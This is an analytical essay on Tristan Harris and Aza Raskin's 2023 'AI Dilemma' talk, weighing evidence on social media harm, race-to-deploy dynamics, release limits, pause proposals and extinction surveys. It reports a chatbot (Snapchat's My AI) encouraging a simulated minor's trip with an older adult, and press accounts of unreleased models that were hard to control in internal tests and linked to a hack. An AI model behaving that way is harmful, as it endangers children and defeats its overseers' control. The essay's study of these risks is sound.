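# "The A.I. Dilemma": Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin's 2023 case for slowing the release of large language models

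## The talk, the essay and the argument from social media

"The A.I. Dilemma" is a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. They argued that AI companies were racing to put language models into public use before anyone understood what the models could do, and that society was about to repeat the mistake it had made with social media. Harris had worked at Google as a design ethicist. Raskin, once head of user experience at Mozilla Labs, invented infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading posts so that a feed never ends. The two founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit, with Randima Fernando in 2018. Both appear in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary on how social media companies capture and sell attention. Thirty-eight million households watched the film in its first month.

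OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Harris and Raskin gave their talk, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), on 9 March 2023 at a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March. On 24 March the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), an essay Harris and Raskin had written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The same day, the Center for Humane Technology released the talk as a podcast episode, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), and a video followed in April.

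A large language model is an AI system trained to predict text. During training it receives passages with words missing and predicts the missing words, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve later predictions. After enough training the model can write, answer questions and produce working code. Harris and Raskin emphasized the transformer, a 2017 design that lets researchers treat images, sound and even DNA as kinds of language. Fields that used to have separate textbooks now shared one method, so an advance in any of them helped the rest. This was one reason the speakers expected progress to speed up.

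Harris and Raskin objected to how companies were releasing the models. They asked for slower public release, with research free to continue. They set aside the possibility of machines outgrowing human control, which they called a real concern but someone else's subject. They did not deny AI's benefits, and Raskin himself works on using it to decode animal communication.

### Three rules and a first contact

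The argument starts from three rules of technology. The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities, which the law usually does not yet cover. In Raskin's example, nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came on the market, and the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to devise one almost from scratch. The second rule is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate, because none of them can stop it alone.

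The third rule is too strong as a general law. Companies constantly race for customers, and this usually produces cheaper and better goods. A race turns tragic only if the winning strategy also does damage that falls on others. Harris and Raskin need an example of such a race, and they offer social media.

Harris and Raskin call social media humanity's first contact with AI. They mean the software that ranks a feed, which predicts which photo or video will keep a particular person scrolling and then shows it. Raskin calls this "curation AI" because it picks among things that people have made. Its engineers were trying to maximize engagement, and Harris grants that none of them intended the harms that came with it. The harms he lists are information overload, addiction, doomscrolling, the sexualization of children, shorter attention spans, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy.

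The phrase "humanity lost", which appears in both the talk and the essay, means that these harms happened and that nobody has managed to undo them. Raskin thinks that taking on addiction, disinformation and mental health problems one at a time is like playing whack-a-mole, because he sees the same contest for attention behind all of them. In that contest, a company that holds back loses users to competitors that don't.

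Harris and Raskin say nobody has undone the harm from social media because of entanglement, the point at which institutions depend on a technology so heavily that regulating it becomes very hard. A teenager without a Snapchat or Instagram account is socially excluded. Journalists have to promote their work on Twitter, elections run through the platforms, and the companies are now so large that removing one would hurt the world economy. Entanglement makes the argument urgent, because a regulator who waits for clear proof of harm may get it only when it has become too difficult to act on. The talk doesn't discuss the drawback of acting early, which is that the regulator has to guess which harms are coming.

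Harris and Raskin call large language models the second contact, or "creation AI", because they make the text, images and voices themselves. They expected automated hacking, scams with cloned voices, blackmail and propaganda fitted to each reader. They also expected the contest for attention to become a "race to intimacy", won by whichever chatbot becomes closest to a person. Their example at the time was Replika, a company that sells chatbot friends. Later harms from companion chatbots have made this forecast harder to dismiss.

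Raskin illustrated how such a chatbot might gain influence over people with a game he called AlphaPersuade, after AlphaGo, the program that became better than any human at Go by playing against itself. Two AI players each get a secret topic, and each tries to make the other say good things about its topic. He said that repeating this millions of times would produce an AI more persuasive than any human. That doesn't follow, because the rules that determine the winner in Go are the same whoever is playing, while a program that learns to persuade a copy of itself learns what works on that copy. How much of it would work on people would need to be tested in experiments with people.

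### Harari and language

The essay keeps the outline of the talk, and Harari adds an argument that an AI could be dangerous even if all it could do was talk. Harari and colleagues call language the "operating system" of human culture. Laws, money, religions and nations exist because people tell one another about them and believe it. An AI that masters language could therefore influence all of these without robots or brain implants, and could even get people to shoot others by telling them a story.

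They then argue that democracy is a conversation that relies on language, so once machines can manipulate language, the conversation breaks down and democracy with it. They wrote that by 2028 humans might no longer be running the US presidential race.

The step from fluency to control is doubtful. Harari and colleagues support it with chess, where no human can now hope to beat a computer, and ask what happens when the same thing occurs in art, politics or religion. But voters, unlike chess players, can consult a friend, and they have had long practice at discounting skilled talkers. The essay cites no measurement of how far a language model can move anyone's opinion. A weaker version of the argument is that if fluent text costs almost nothing, people may stop being able to tell whether they are talking to a person, and that alone could spoil a good deal of public conversation even if the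 machines persuade nobody.

### The race to deploy

Harris supported the claim of a race with adoption figures and news that was days old. He said Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months. The comparison is a little unfair, since Facebook began as a site for college students when far fewer people were online. It also measures how fast people adopted each product, not why the company released it. His next example comes closer to showing a company's motives. Microsoft had just begun to build its Bing chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar, and Harris reported that the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described the pace as frantic.

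Snapchat, whose users are mostly young, had added a chatbot called My AI. It was pinned to the top of the list of friends and was available after the friends had gone to bed. Harris said Snapchat had added it because it expected to lose to competitors if it held off. Raskin had tried the chatbot that same day while posing as a 13-year-old. He wrote that someone 18 years older, whom he had met on Snapchat, was taking him on a romantic trip out of state. My AI answered that the trip sounded like a lot of fun. When he asked how to make a first sexual experience special, it told him to wait until he was ready and to practise safe sex, and then suggested candles or music.

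This was one man sending a handful of messages, so it can't establish how often My AI failed. It does show that Snapchat had given teenagers the chatbot without a reliable safeguard against adults who groom children, one of the most foreseeable dangers on a messaging app.

Harris said that none of the companies can stop the race on its own. A simple game between two companies illustrates his point, using made-up numbers that don't come from the talk or the essay. Each company can either wait and test its model for longer, or rush it out. If both wait, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it takes the market and gets 4, and the other gets 0. The table gives one company's payoff for each choice, with a last row for the case where a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for rushing.

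| The company's choice | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without the penalty, a company does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival waits, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival rushes. Game theorists call rushing the dominant strategy. Both companies therefore rush and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both waited. A promise to wait doesn't change these payoffs, so neither company has reason to trust the other's promise. With the penalty, a company gets 3 by waiting and 2 by rushing if the rival waits, and 0 by waiting and −1 by rushing if the rival rushes, so waiting becomes dominant. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

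A critic would challenge the assumption that both companies do better when both wait. Early release might instead teach companies how to fix their models, so that both do better when both rush. This would swap the 3 and the 1 in the table. Rushing would still dominate, but it would lead to the better result, and the penalty would only do harm. The table also counts only what the companies get, while the tragedy in the third rule falls mostly on the public. If both companies do well by rushing and other people bear the damage, the companies face no dilemma, and the problem is like ordinary pollution. A penalty might still be right, but the companies probably wouldn't ask for it.

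### Did the feeds do the damage?

So a good deal depends on whether rushing does harm, and for that Harris and Raskin rely on what happened with social media. Researchers have run unusually direct tests of its effect on polarization. During the 2020 US election, academics and staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed what consenting users saw for three months. In one experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, they replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the hypothesis was that this would reduce polarization over issues. It did not significantly reduce it, or significantly change affective polarization, which is dislike of the other political side. Another experiment removed most reshared posts from the feed. According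 to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, users then knew less about the news and were no less polarized.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of echo chambers in an experiment among 23,377 Facebook users. They reduced how often treated users saw posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, against 53.7% for everyone else in the study. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude, including affective polarization, and could rule out effects as small as 0.12 standard deviations. Meta's involvement is a fair reason for suspicion, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

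These results count against the claim that feeds polarized America, but they don't refute it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) explains why. A standard experiment assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on how other people are treated, but on a social network it does. Years of recommendations may also have shaped whom a person follows, and altering the ranking for a few months doesn't change that list of accounts.

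In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, without help from the company. They report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that turning the ranking off did not change users' politics, just as on Facebook. Turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The ranking led them to follow conservative activists, and users kept following such accounts after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches a feed off can therefore miss effects the feed has already had. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the ranking on or off had no effect on affective polarization, the harm that Harris and Raskin named.

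A larger experiment did produce a statistically significant drop in polarization. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers recruited 9,386 adults in 2024 and used a browser extension to re-rank their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, mostly with rankings built to calm political hostility. They found no significant effect on mental health, another of the ten main outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that ranking matters and that companies could build gentler feeds. It doesn't show whether the ordinary feeds made people more hostile in the first place, and the essay's claim that they "unraveled democracy" goes well beyond anything in these experiments.

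The case is stronger for young people, and much of the recent evidence comes from a trial. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children. Swift (2026) reports in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey* that Raskin testified on 26 February 2026 that he could not stop using his own invention even though he understood the psychology behind it. On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. It counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million. The number of violations depended on how many people under 18 had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026) presents the verdict more broadly, as one on children's mental health.

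The broader question went to the judge, who ruled on 6 August. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge found that Meta's platforms were a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis and a substantial contributor to it. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and the medical literature to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. By Ward's estimate, these children made up 21% of those in the age group with any mental health problem.

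Ward adjusted those figures only for other influences that the survey had recorded, and it is hard to tell from a single survey whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time on it. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified for the state that most studies which follow adolescents over time point to social media as a cause of depression, and that people who cut down on it in experiments become less lonely and depressed. Three experts for Meta replied that the research does not definitively establish a cause. The judge thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole.

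That is a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, and it requires less proof than many scientists would. Under New Mexico law, a cause need not be the only explanation and can work together with others. The judge acknowledged several other causes, including abuse, neglect and poor neighbourhoods, and said that TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat shared the blame. According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, the ruling limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month and requires warnings on the platforms. The court also ordered Meta to pay $567 million. Meta has said it will appeal. Harm to some adolescents looks likely, and a court has accepted it after hearing both sides, but the size of the harm is still in dispute.

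### What the analogy needs

The claim that "humanity lost" assumes that social media caused the harms attributed to it, as does any forecast that language models will do to democracy what social media feeds supposedly did. The evidence that social media caused polarization is thin, but there is enough evidence that it harmed young people to make the warning reasonable, especially about chatbots built for teenagers.

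The race to deploy could be real even if Facebook had never harmed anybody, because it requires only that a company that waits loses users to one that doesn't. The race to intimacy is similar, since a company that earns more when people stay longer has a motive to build a chatbot they won't want to leave. On this point the trial record helps Harris and Raskin more than the polarization research does. The First Judicial District Court heard that an internal Meta report had described autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like" as early as 2018, and it found that the company ranked posts for engagement for teenagers as well as adults. But a race isn't in itself a reason to slow down. Someone also has to show that language models released in a hurry hurt people, by studying the models themselves, as Raskin did in a small way with My AI.

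Entanglement depends only on how much people have come to rely on the product, so it doesn't depend on the disputed harms either. Meta had owned Instagram for fourteen years when the New Mexico judge, having found a public nuisance, said that many residents value the company's platforms and that the remedy must not make those platforms uncompetitive or unworkable.

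## The proposal to slow public release, and the objections to it

Harris and Raskin wanted society to act on language models before it came to depend on them. They had asked the AI safety experts they knew what would help most, and reported that everyone gave the same answer, which was to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models. Research and the building of new models would continue. But makers would have to show that a model was safe before putting it into a product, as drug and aircraft makers must, and until they did, everyone else could presume it was unsafe.

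The comparison with drugs puts the burden of proof on the maker but doesn't establish how much proof is enough. A drug trial tests one substance against one illness at a known dose, whereas a language model has no single use, and Harris and Raskin themselves said that nobody has the means to find out everything a model can do. If that is right, no maker could prove a model safe in general, and a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban. The word "selectively" suggests a milder rule, such as keeping a chatbot out of a teenagers' messaging app until it passes tests for grooming. Harris and Raskin didn't say which products they would hold back, who would judge the evidence or how long the delay should last.

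Raskin also relayed two proposals from other people, both prompted by the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta had just offered the model to researchers who filled in a form, which Raskin called perfunctory, and within days it was on the message board 4chan. The first proposal was a "know your customer" check, in which a company finds out who is receiving a model before handing it over. The second was liability, under which a company would pay if someone leaked its model and others misused it, much as a parent pays for what a child breaks in a supermarket. The check would do little about a chatbot that is open to everybody. Liability could do more because, like the penalty in the two-company game, it would give companies a reason to test for longer. The Center for Humane Technology later developed a legal framework based on liability.

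Harris also wanted the companies to negotiate an agreement, since none of them could stop alone, and he wanted a public discussion. His model for the discussion was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. A long studio debate followed, and the guests included people who wanted to keep building weapons. Raskin imagined the heads of the major laboratories appearing on television with leading safety experts and civic figures.

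Harari and colleagues were vaguer in the essay. They asked world leaders to "buy time" to upgrade 19th-century institutions but named no mechanism for doing so. They wrote that AI should not become entangled with billions of lives faster than cultures can safely absorb it. That is a reasonable wish, but it includes no measure a regulator could use.

### Above-ground testing

Harris compared the public deployment of AI to testing nuclear weapons above ground. The comparison fits the proposal better than he explained. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere but still allowed underground tests. The agreement greatly reduced fallout on people who had no say in the matter. It didn't end the arms race, and both superpowers carried out most of their tests underground. Limiting the release of AI models would similarly spare the public some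 exposure while letting laboratories continue their research.

Harris distinguished AI from nuclear weapons, which need uranium that few countries can afford. He said AI is decentralized and, like calculus, available to everyone. That overstates the difference. Earlier in the same talk, he had said that only the huge AI laboratories could pay for the billion-dollar computing clusters that new models required. Few organisations can train a leading model, but once its parameters are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. An agreement among a handful of laboratories might therefore hold for products that run on the companies' own computers, but a single laboratory outside the agreement could undo much of it by publishing the parameters of a similarly strong model.

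### The open letter

That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made a different proposal. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

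The Institute also wanted liability for harm and a way to track leaked models, so the two proposals overlap. But the Institute wanted to pause the training of more powerful models, whereas Harris and Raskin wanted to slow public release. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Institute explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so Snapchat could have kept My AI. Harris and Raskin's plan would have allowed OpenAI to go straight on to train a successor to GPT-4.

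Harari, Harris and Raskin signed the letter, according to TechPlugged's *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause*. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* also lists Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder who had introduced the talk. The signatures are a little awkward because Harris had assured his audience that the proposal was not about stopping research or the building of AI. Someone can consistently want both slower release and a short break in the largest training runs, and the Institute acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with all of the letter. But after signing it, Harris and Raskin could no longer say they were asking only for slower release.

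### Learning from the public

OpenAI had already argued for releasing models early. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, its chief executive Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition to powerful AI is better than a sudden one. If a company releases a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, it learns about faults that its own tests missed, and people and governments can adjust while the stakes are fairly low, rather than facing all the changes at once after the company has held its models back for years.

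Harris and Raskin answer that the releases were not gradual. ChatGPT had spread very quickly, and GPT-4 came out less than four months after it, leaving schools and legislatures very little time to adjust. Entanglement also makes the lessons less useful, since a fault is harder to correct once people depend on the product.

The My AI test partly supports both sides. Raskin could find the fault only because Snapchat had released the chatbot, but he found it by sending a few messages, which Snapchat's own staff could have done. Public use reveals more about faults that appear once in a million conversations, or after a lonely person has talked to the same chatbot for months. A company could begin looking for many of these with a few thousand adult volunteers. OpenAI was right that a laboratory can't anticipate everything, but this is a reason for releasing chatbots in small steps and doesn't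 justify giving a new one to teenagers.

Some AI companies have since moved towards the rule that Harris and Raskin wanted. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, proposed in June 2026 that the law require developers of the most capable models to test them and have an independent evaluator review the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals.

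The usual complaint about such rules is regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape them to keep competitors out. Safety testing costs money, and OpenAI or Google can afford it more easily than a newcomer can. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a threshold. Such exemptions answer much of the complaint, but they leave a gap for the harms Harris and Raskin had in mind, because a small company with a modest model can still sell a companion chatbot to a 13-year-old.

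### Present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the open letter on different grounds. The Future of Life Institute had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models in support of its letter. The paper is usually called "Stochastic Parrots" after its description of a model as a system that stitches together likely words without regard to meaning. In a statement on 31 March 2023, the four replied that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

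The Institute responded to this kind of criticism by saying that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive" concerns. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which was about the limited attention of legislators and journalists.

The objection applies to Harris and Raskin too, though with less force. Both the talk and the essay begin with a survey figure about human extinction, and Harris pointed out to his audience that he and Raskin had not been talking about bias, deepfakes or lost jobs. But the talk also covered two present harms, scams with cloned voices and My AI's failure to recognise grooming. The four critics also wanted companies to be responsible for making their systems safe, which is close to what Harris proposed, so they had more reason to object to how he presented the problem than to what he wanted done about it.

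### Losing to China

Harris and Raskin expected the objection that a slower America would lose to China. Their main reply, and the only one in the essay, was that reckless release would itself make the West lose, because a democracy can't function when its culture has become incoherent. This relies on the claim that social media had already done such damage, but the evidence on polarization is thin. The reply also doesn't address the worry many people have that China will pull ahead in weapons or industry. That depends on who has the better models, however well citizens get along.

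They added that Beijing considered language models unsafe and didn't release them to its own population, because it couldn't be sure of stopping them from discussing Tiananmen Square. That changed within six months, when Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the Chinese public in August 2023 with the government's approval. Chinese laboratories have since gone further and published their models' parameters. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 2023 entries are all American or French, and the 2026 entries are all Chinese.

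Raskin also argued that American open releases were helping China catch up, citing the LLaMA leak. That was plausible when the leading open model was American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months.

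An American company that kept its parameters private today would therefore withhold little that Chinese laboratories couldn't get from a stronger model at home. A narrower version of Raskin's argument may still hold. A laboratory can train its own model on answers from a competitor's chatbot, so releasing the closed American models more slowly might still slow imitation.

Lastly, Harris said that US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, would help the United States keep its lead while American laboratories did research as fast as they liked but released less. The United States still leads. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Raschka's figure is smaller, but it covers only public models, and he notes that laboratories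 may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Neither figure shows how much of the lead is due to the controls. Harris also didn't mention that customers and investors pay for much of the research, so a company with less to sell may struggle to keep doing research at the same pace.

The short gap is a bigger problem for the release proposal than who leads. If American companies held back a dangerous model, a Chinese laboratory might publish one about as capable a few months later, and the US could not take it out of circulation. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute could say that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot might now catch up about halfway through such a pause. The US could try to restrict open-weight models, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and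 decided against it.

Limits on release can still be useful. Most teenagers will never download and run a model themselves, so they use what companies put in their apps. A government can set conditions for a chatbot inside Snapchat wherever the underlying model comes from. It has much less control over a criminal who has a copy of the parameters and wants help with hacking.

### Models that stay inside the company

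Slower release may also leave the strongest models where outsiders can't examine them, a problem that had become pressing by late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. The sources said that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, which would go further than Harris had asked, and some wanted to stop training new models altogether.

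The sources were anonymous, and people frightened by a model may be more willing to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. But an Anthropic spokesperson conceded the central point on the record, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but slower releases alone would not have prevented an incident of that kind.

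In the talk, Raskin had already given a reason to expect this problem. He said that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes stronger versions of itself, and he described models that generated their own training data and sped up computer code. A company can do all of that without any outside users. Harris and Raskin still asked only for limits on release, perhaps because they had left the subject of loss of control to others.

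The debate of 2026 is largely about what happens before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for models' capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and sets out principles for a law. As Parekh summarises them, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a leading model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with employee-like access.

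Amodei also wants a waiting period, which he suggests should be 60 to 90 days at first, before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent a runaway cycle in which each model quickly builds a better successor that people don't understand. A regulator could lengthen the wait.

The waiting period may achieve less than it appears to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in an existing model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly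 reduce the risk. The calculation depends on a speculative forecast and leaves out his other proposals, but it suggests that the waiting period would need to be much longer, or that the power to block training would have to provide most of the delay.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. So one company can slow down somewhat on its own, and Harris was too absolute if he meant that none could. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic should go much further and stop unconditionally. He interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as the extra delay that Amodei will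 accept only if OpenAI and the others do too.

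## How the talk was received, and how its claims have held up

Millions of people watched the talk on YouTube, and Harris repeated its most alarming statistic on NBC. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, accused Harris of making a business out of panic and wanted the New York Times to correct the essay. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that the statistic was based on so few people's responses. In a thread posted the day after the essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called its conclusions about what to do "spot on", but thought its exaggerations gave free advertising to the companies it criticised.

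### The survey and the aeroplane

Harris said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. He then asked whether anyone would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

Harris's figure of "half of AI researchers" comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The project contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. To keep the questionnaire short, it put most questions to only some of them, and 162 people answered the one about loss of control. Mitchell pointed out that Harris's "half" was therefore 81 people.

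The question was about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The talk omitted those words. The essay included them, but it wrongly attributed the answer to more than 700 researchers and wrongly applied it to future AI systems in general. AI Impacts had asked a separate group of 149 that broader question. Their median answer was 5%, so fewer than half can have said 10% or more.

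The broader question oddly got the lower answer, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggested that the difference might be due to chance, because different people answered each question and the midpoint of opinion fell close to the boundary between 5% and 10%.

Mitchell's count is less damaging than it sounds. If the 162 were a random sample of the field, the standard error would be the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 162, or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, just under 8 points either way, so the true share would probably lie between 42% and 58%. Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it assigned the questions at random, so the 162 fairly represent the people who replied.

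It is harder to know whether those people represent the field. The margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling, and more than four in five of the researchers contacted never answered. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, a larger survey would have the same bias with a smaller margin of error. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if they were three times as likely to respond. If 25 in every 100 researchers were worried, there would then be 75 replies from them for every 75 from everyone else, and the survey would put the worried share at 50% instead of 25%.

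Grace thinks a bias that large is unlikely. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered the first question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable AI gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence for the median but weaker evidence for Harris's figure, because a group can have a median of 5% even if far fewer than half its members say 10% or more.

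The result held up when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The share was again highest for the question about loss of control, which 661 people answered. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2025, which answers Weiss-Blatt's complaint that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. AI Impacts has also released the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

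None of this shows that the survey answers are good forecasts. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, people with a record of accurate forecasting gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The same research project found that one group's estimates fell almost a millionfold when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that nobody has reproduced this result. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

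The main trouble with the aeroplane comparison is that engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from physics, tests and the record of earlier flights, whereas, as Giansiracusa objected, nothing comparable supports the AI figures. A passenger also decides about one flight today, but the survey question was about future systems and had no date, so the answers gave no reason to think that using ChatGPT in 2023 carried a 10% risk of extinction. A weaker comparison would have served Harris better. An airline can't sell tickets for a plane if its engineers can't say how safe it is, and his actual proposal was close to applying that rule to AI.

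Some AI researchers have since become more alarmed. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no stated time limit. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. These people chose to speak out, so they may not be typical.

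O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict Grace's results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. But it suggests that Harris picked a concern few researchers would have put first. Grace puts the response rate at only 4%, and Tech Brew (2025) dates the survey to the summer of 2024, before much of the recent alarm.

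Researchers may also have moved closer to Harris's view on the pace of AI development. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of those asked said slower progress would make them more optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

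### Sudden abilities, theory of mind and chemistry

Harris and Raskin based their claim that nobody knows everything a model can do partly on abilities that had appeared without warning. They described models that failed at arithmetic at one size after another and then, "boom", could do it. Researchers call this an emergent capability, meaning one that larger models have but smaller models of the same kind lack.

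Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the test. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and the model gets credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3% (0.5 to the fifth power). At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95%, 77%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a sudden rise in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

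This takes away much of the mystery but less of the danger. Someone using the model to do accounts needs all five digits to be right, and a smooth curve helps with forecasting only if somebody has thought to measure the skill. Still, the claim that "no one can actually predict" was too strong. Five days after the talk, OpenAI published a technical report describing how it had forecast GPT-4's score on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

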